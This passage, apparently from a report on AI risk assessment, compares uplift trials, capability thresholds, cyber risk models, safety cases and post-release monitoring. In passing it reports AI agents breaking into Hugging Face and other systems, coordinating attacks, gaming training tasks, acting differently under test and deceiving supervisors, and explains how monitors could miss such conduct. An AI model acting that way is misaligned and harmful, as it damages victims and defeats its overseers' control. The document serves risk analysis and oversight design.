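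To test a model against a threshold, evaluators need realistic tasks, good tools for the model and a large enough computing budget. They don't need a control group, and often don't need human participants. The same test works whether a criminal directs the model or the model acts by itself, so thresholds suit agents much better than trials of novices do.

Passing a capability test is more informative than failing one. A model that breaks into a well-protected system clearly has the ability, but if it fails, the evaluators may have given it too little time or poor tools.

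Even a clear pass doesn't show how much harm will follow. Suppose two models can both break into a hospital's network, one for $20 and the other for $20,000. Both meet the same threshold, but many more criminals could afford the first. Murray and colleagues add that a company that measures ability but not risk can't tell how much its safeguards reduce risk or whether they are sufficient. They also warn that testing abilities separately doesn't show how those abilities combine. A model that writes good phishing emails and another that exploits software flaws may each seem manageable, but a model that does both could carry out a whole attack.

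Someone also has to decide what happens once a model reaches the threshold. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can approve or reject its advice. ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post on the 2025 version, criticizes OpenAI for not specifying how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked. The post also points out that only the cyber thresholds triggered safeguards against misalignment. A model that was poor at hacking but good at deceiving its supervisors could therefore have avoided those safeguards.

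### Putting numbers on the risk

Murray and colleagues try to estimate the harm itself. Each of their nine cyber models combines a type of attacker, a target and a method. In one, a criminal gang breaks into a small company through a flaw in an internet-facing application. The gang steals the company's data and encrypts the originals, so it can demand money both to unlock the files and to keep them private.

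The researchers divide the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of hackers' tactics, and include a step only if failing at it would stop the attack. They use past incidents, police and government data and security companies' records to estimate the risk when attackers don't have AI. Experts then estimate how each number would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. For the ransomware scenario, the human experts made their estimates twice, with a discussion in between.

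The table follows the same structure, but its figures are invented to show the arithmetic.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking in through the application | 50% of attempts succeed × 80% find a usable flaw = 40% | 50% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 64% |
| Stealing the data | 50% | 50% |
| Encrypting the files | 50% | 50% |
| **Chance of completing the attack** | 5% | 8% |
| Number of gangs | 50 | 60 |
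| Attempts per gang per year | 40 | 60 |
| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $220,000 |
| **Expected damage per year** | $20 million | $63 million |

A trial could measure the rise from 5% to 8%, a factor of 1.6. But expected damage more than triples, because AI also increases the number of gangs, their attempts and the damage they do.

Each estimate is uncertain, and multiplying them compounds the uncertainty. To account for this, Murray and colleagues use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each quantity from the experts' range and multiplies the values. Suppose that with AI, the number of gangs, the attempts, the chance of success and the damage could each be half or double the figure in the table. If the errors are independent, the 95% range for yearly damage runs from about $16 million to $250 million. This range includes the $20 million expected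 without AI, so the estimate is consistent with AI making no difference. The range is wider if the experts overestimate everything or underestimate everything.

In the real study, the experts' estimates of uplift varied more as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the method's estimates are least certain for the most capable AI. In the models, AI also did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. This is a useful check on the trials, in which novices often gained most, though it rests on estimates rather than observed attacks.

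The benchmarks are another weak point. Murray and colleagues used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws. Neither tests social engineering (tricking people into giving access), so the experts had to guess how well an AI system that was good at hacking exercises would deceive people. Cybench was also quickly becoming too easy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% of it and Claude 4.5 about 60%.

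The models leave out some harm as well. They measure harm in dollars, although an attack on a water system could kill people. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) adds that data on cyber risk are scarce, the field changes quickly, and an attack can spread from one connected system to another. A model of a single company would miss most of the damage if a thousand other companies used that company's software.

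Even so, experts can use the models to find exactly where they disagree. For instance, two experts might agree on the chance of success but not on the number of gangs.

The method would be harder to use for persuasion, because researchers have little data on how often a change in belief leads to serious harm. For an AI that acts by itself, they would have to replace the number of attackers with the number of opportunities the model has and how likely it is to misuse them. Researchers have only a few incidents from which to estimate either.

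### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) point out that aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and suggest that they could help companies and governments manage AI.

With a capability threshold, evaluators have to show that a model is dangerous before the rules require anything. A safety case puts the burden on the developer to show that the system is safe. For a training run, the developer might argue that:

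- training is unlikely to teach the model to misbehave;
- the model couldn't leave its sandbox if it tried;
- people would notice an escape in time to stop it.

Each claim needs its own evidence, such as a review of the training tasks, the results of attacks on the sandbox, and a test of how quickly staff respond to alerts. Before release, the developer could add claims about misuse, for example that safeguards stop most dangerous requests, so that one safety case covers both malicious users and a misbehaving model. A human uplift study could support one of the misuse claims.

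The overall argument may be much weaker than one would expect from its parts. If three protections each fail 5% of the time, independently, all three fail together about once in 8,000 cases. But if a single mistake disables all three 1% of the time, they fail together at least once in 100 cases.

OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases on 28 September 2026, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

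*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI releases AI training safety guidelines"), by Bu Shuqing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that OpenAI's safety documents must cover training, containment and monitoring. OpenAI wants staff and AI agents to find flawed training tasks that a model could exploit for a high score, and to track whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the training run pauses automatically.

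Another member of the team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to check the claims, and OpenAI must be ready to pause the affected runs if a new problem undermines the case.

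These rules address some of what went wrong in July, when OpenAI wasn't monitoring the agents. But an automatic pause helps only if the monitor raises an alert, and OpenAI requires monitors that catch known kinds of misalignment. A monitor designed to detect an agent cheating on its own task might have missed hundreds of agents organising an attack together.

The reviewers with vetoes also work for the company that wants to train the model. A dissent report reduces this conflict of interest but doesn't remove it, because its writer is a colleague of the people under review. Companies can also be sincerely wrong about their own models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic later revised its explanation of Claude's break-ins,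 and someone whose job was to argue against the first version might have found the error sooner.

OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable. Evidence from one model may therefore not apply to the next. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) goes further and calls for rethinking the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI. It defines a safety case as an argument about deployment in a given context, and a wrong description of that context can invalidate all the evidence. Anthropic's hacking tests would have been much safer if the test environments had actually lacked internet access.

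### Watching what happens after release

Some assumptions can be checked only against real use. Companies and investigators can look for misuse in accounts, records of agents' actions, victims' reports and threat intelligence (information about what attackers are doing). This evidence covers real motives and defences, which trials mostly lack.

Bu reports that OpenAI's September guidelines require tamper-proof records of agents' activity during reinforcement learning, testing and internal use. After a serious incident, researchers should investigate the cause, for example by changing one part of the training to see whether the behaviour disappears. OpenAI also promises to notify affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings. Researchers could then use the results to correct the assumptions in the next safety case or risk model.

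Incident counts are hard to interpret because nobody knows how many incidents go unnoticed, and a rising count may only mean that detection has improved. Comparing two separate lists can help estimate the total. Suppose a company finds 40 incidents in a year, outside investigators find 30, and 12 are on both lists. The company found 12 of the investigators' 30, or 40%. If those 40 incidents were also 40% of all incidents, there were about 100. The true number is probably higher, because conspicuous incidents are more likely to appear on both lists.

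OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* uses the Hugging Face investigation to argue for stronger security standards across the industry. OpenAI wants governments to require everyone who develops, hosts or uses AI models, including individuals, to secure the systems they control. Including hosts could help with open-weight models, but not when criminals run them on their own computers.

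Monitoring works best for frequent, limited harm, such as fraud, where investigators can learn from early cases and prevent later ones. It is a poor main defence against a pandemic or an AI system that nobody can shut down, because the first serious incident could itself be catastrophic.

### Matching the method to the risk

Trials remain the best evidence when a person makes the important decisions. When an agent does most of the work, tests of its ability and cost are more useful. For AI that acts without being asked, a safety case is the most promising method because it can combine evidence about the model's abilities and propensities with evidence about the company's controls. No method yet fits persuasion well.

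| Method | Cyberattack by a person using AI | Cyberattack by an agent on a person's orders | Persuasion | AI acting on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trials | Best evidence on the chance of success | Useful if the user's decisions affect the result | Good for changes in belief, poor for reach | Unsuitable, because there is no human attacker |
| Capability thresholds | Helpful, but omit what the user contributes | Good for ability, poor for the amount of harm | No agreed level at which persuasion becomes dangerous | Good for ability, but don't cover propensity |
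| Risk models | Useful, with very uncertain numbers of attackers | Useful if they include cost and number of attempts | Weak, with little data linking beliefs to harm | Weak, with few past incidents |
| Safety cases | Can combine trial results with evidence on safeguards | Can add limits on tools and access | Hard to define an acceptable level of influence | Most promising, if the evidence is sound |
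| Monitoring after release | Good for common crimes, too late for the worst | Good if someone can see the agent's actions | Good for finding campaigns, poor for measuring their effect | Useful for minor incidents, too late for a disaster |
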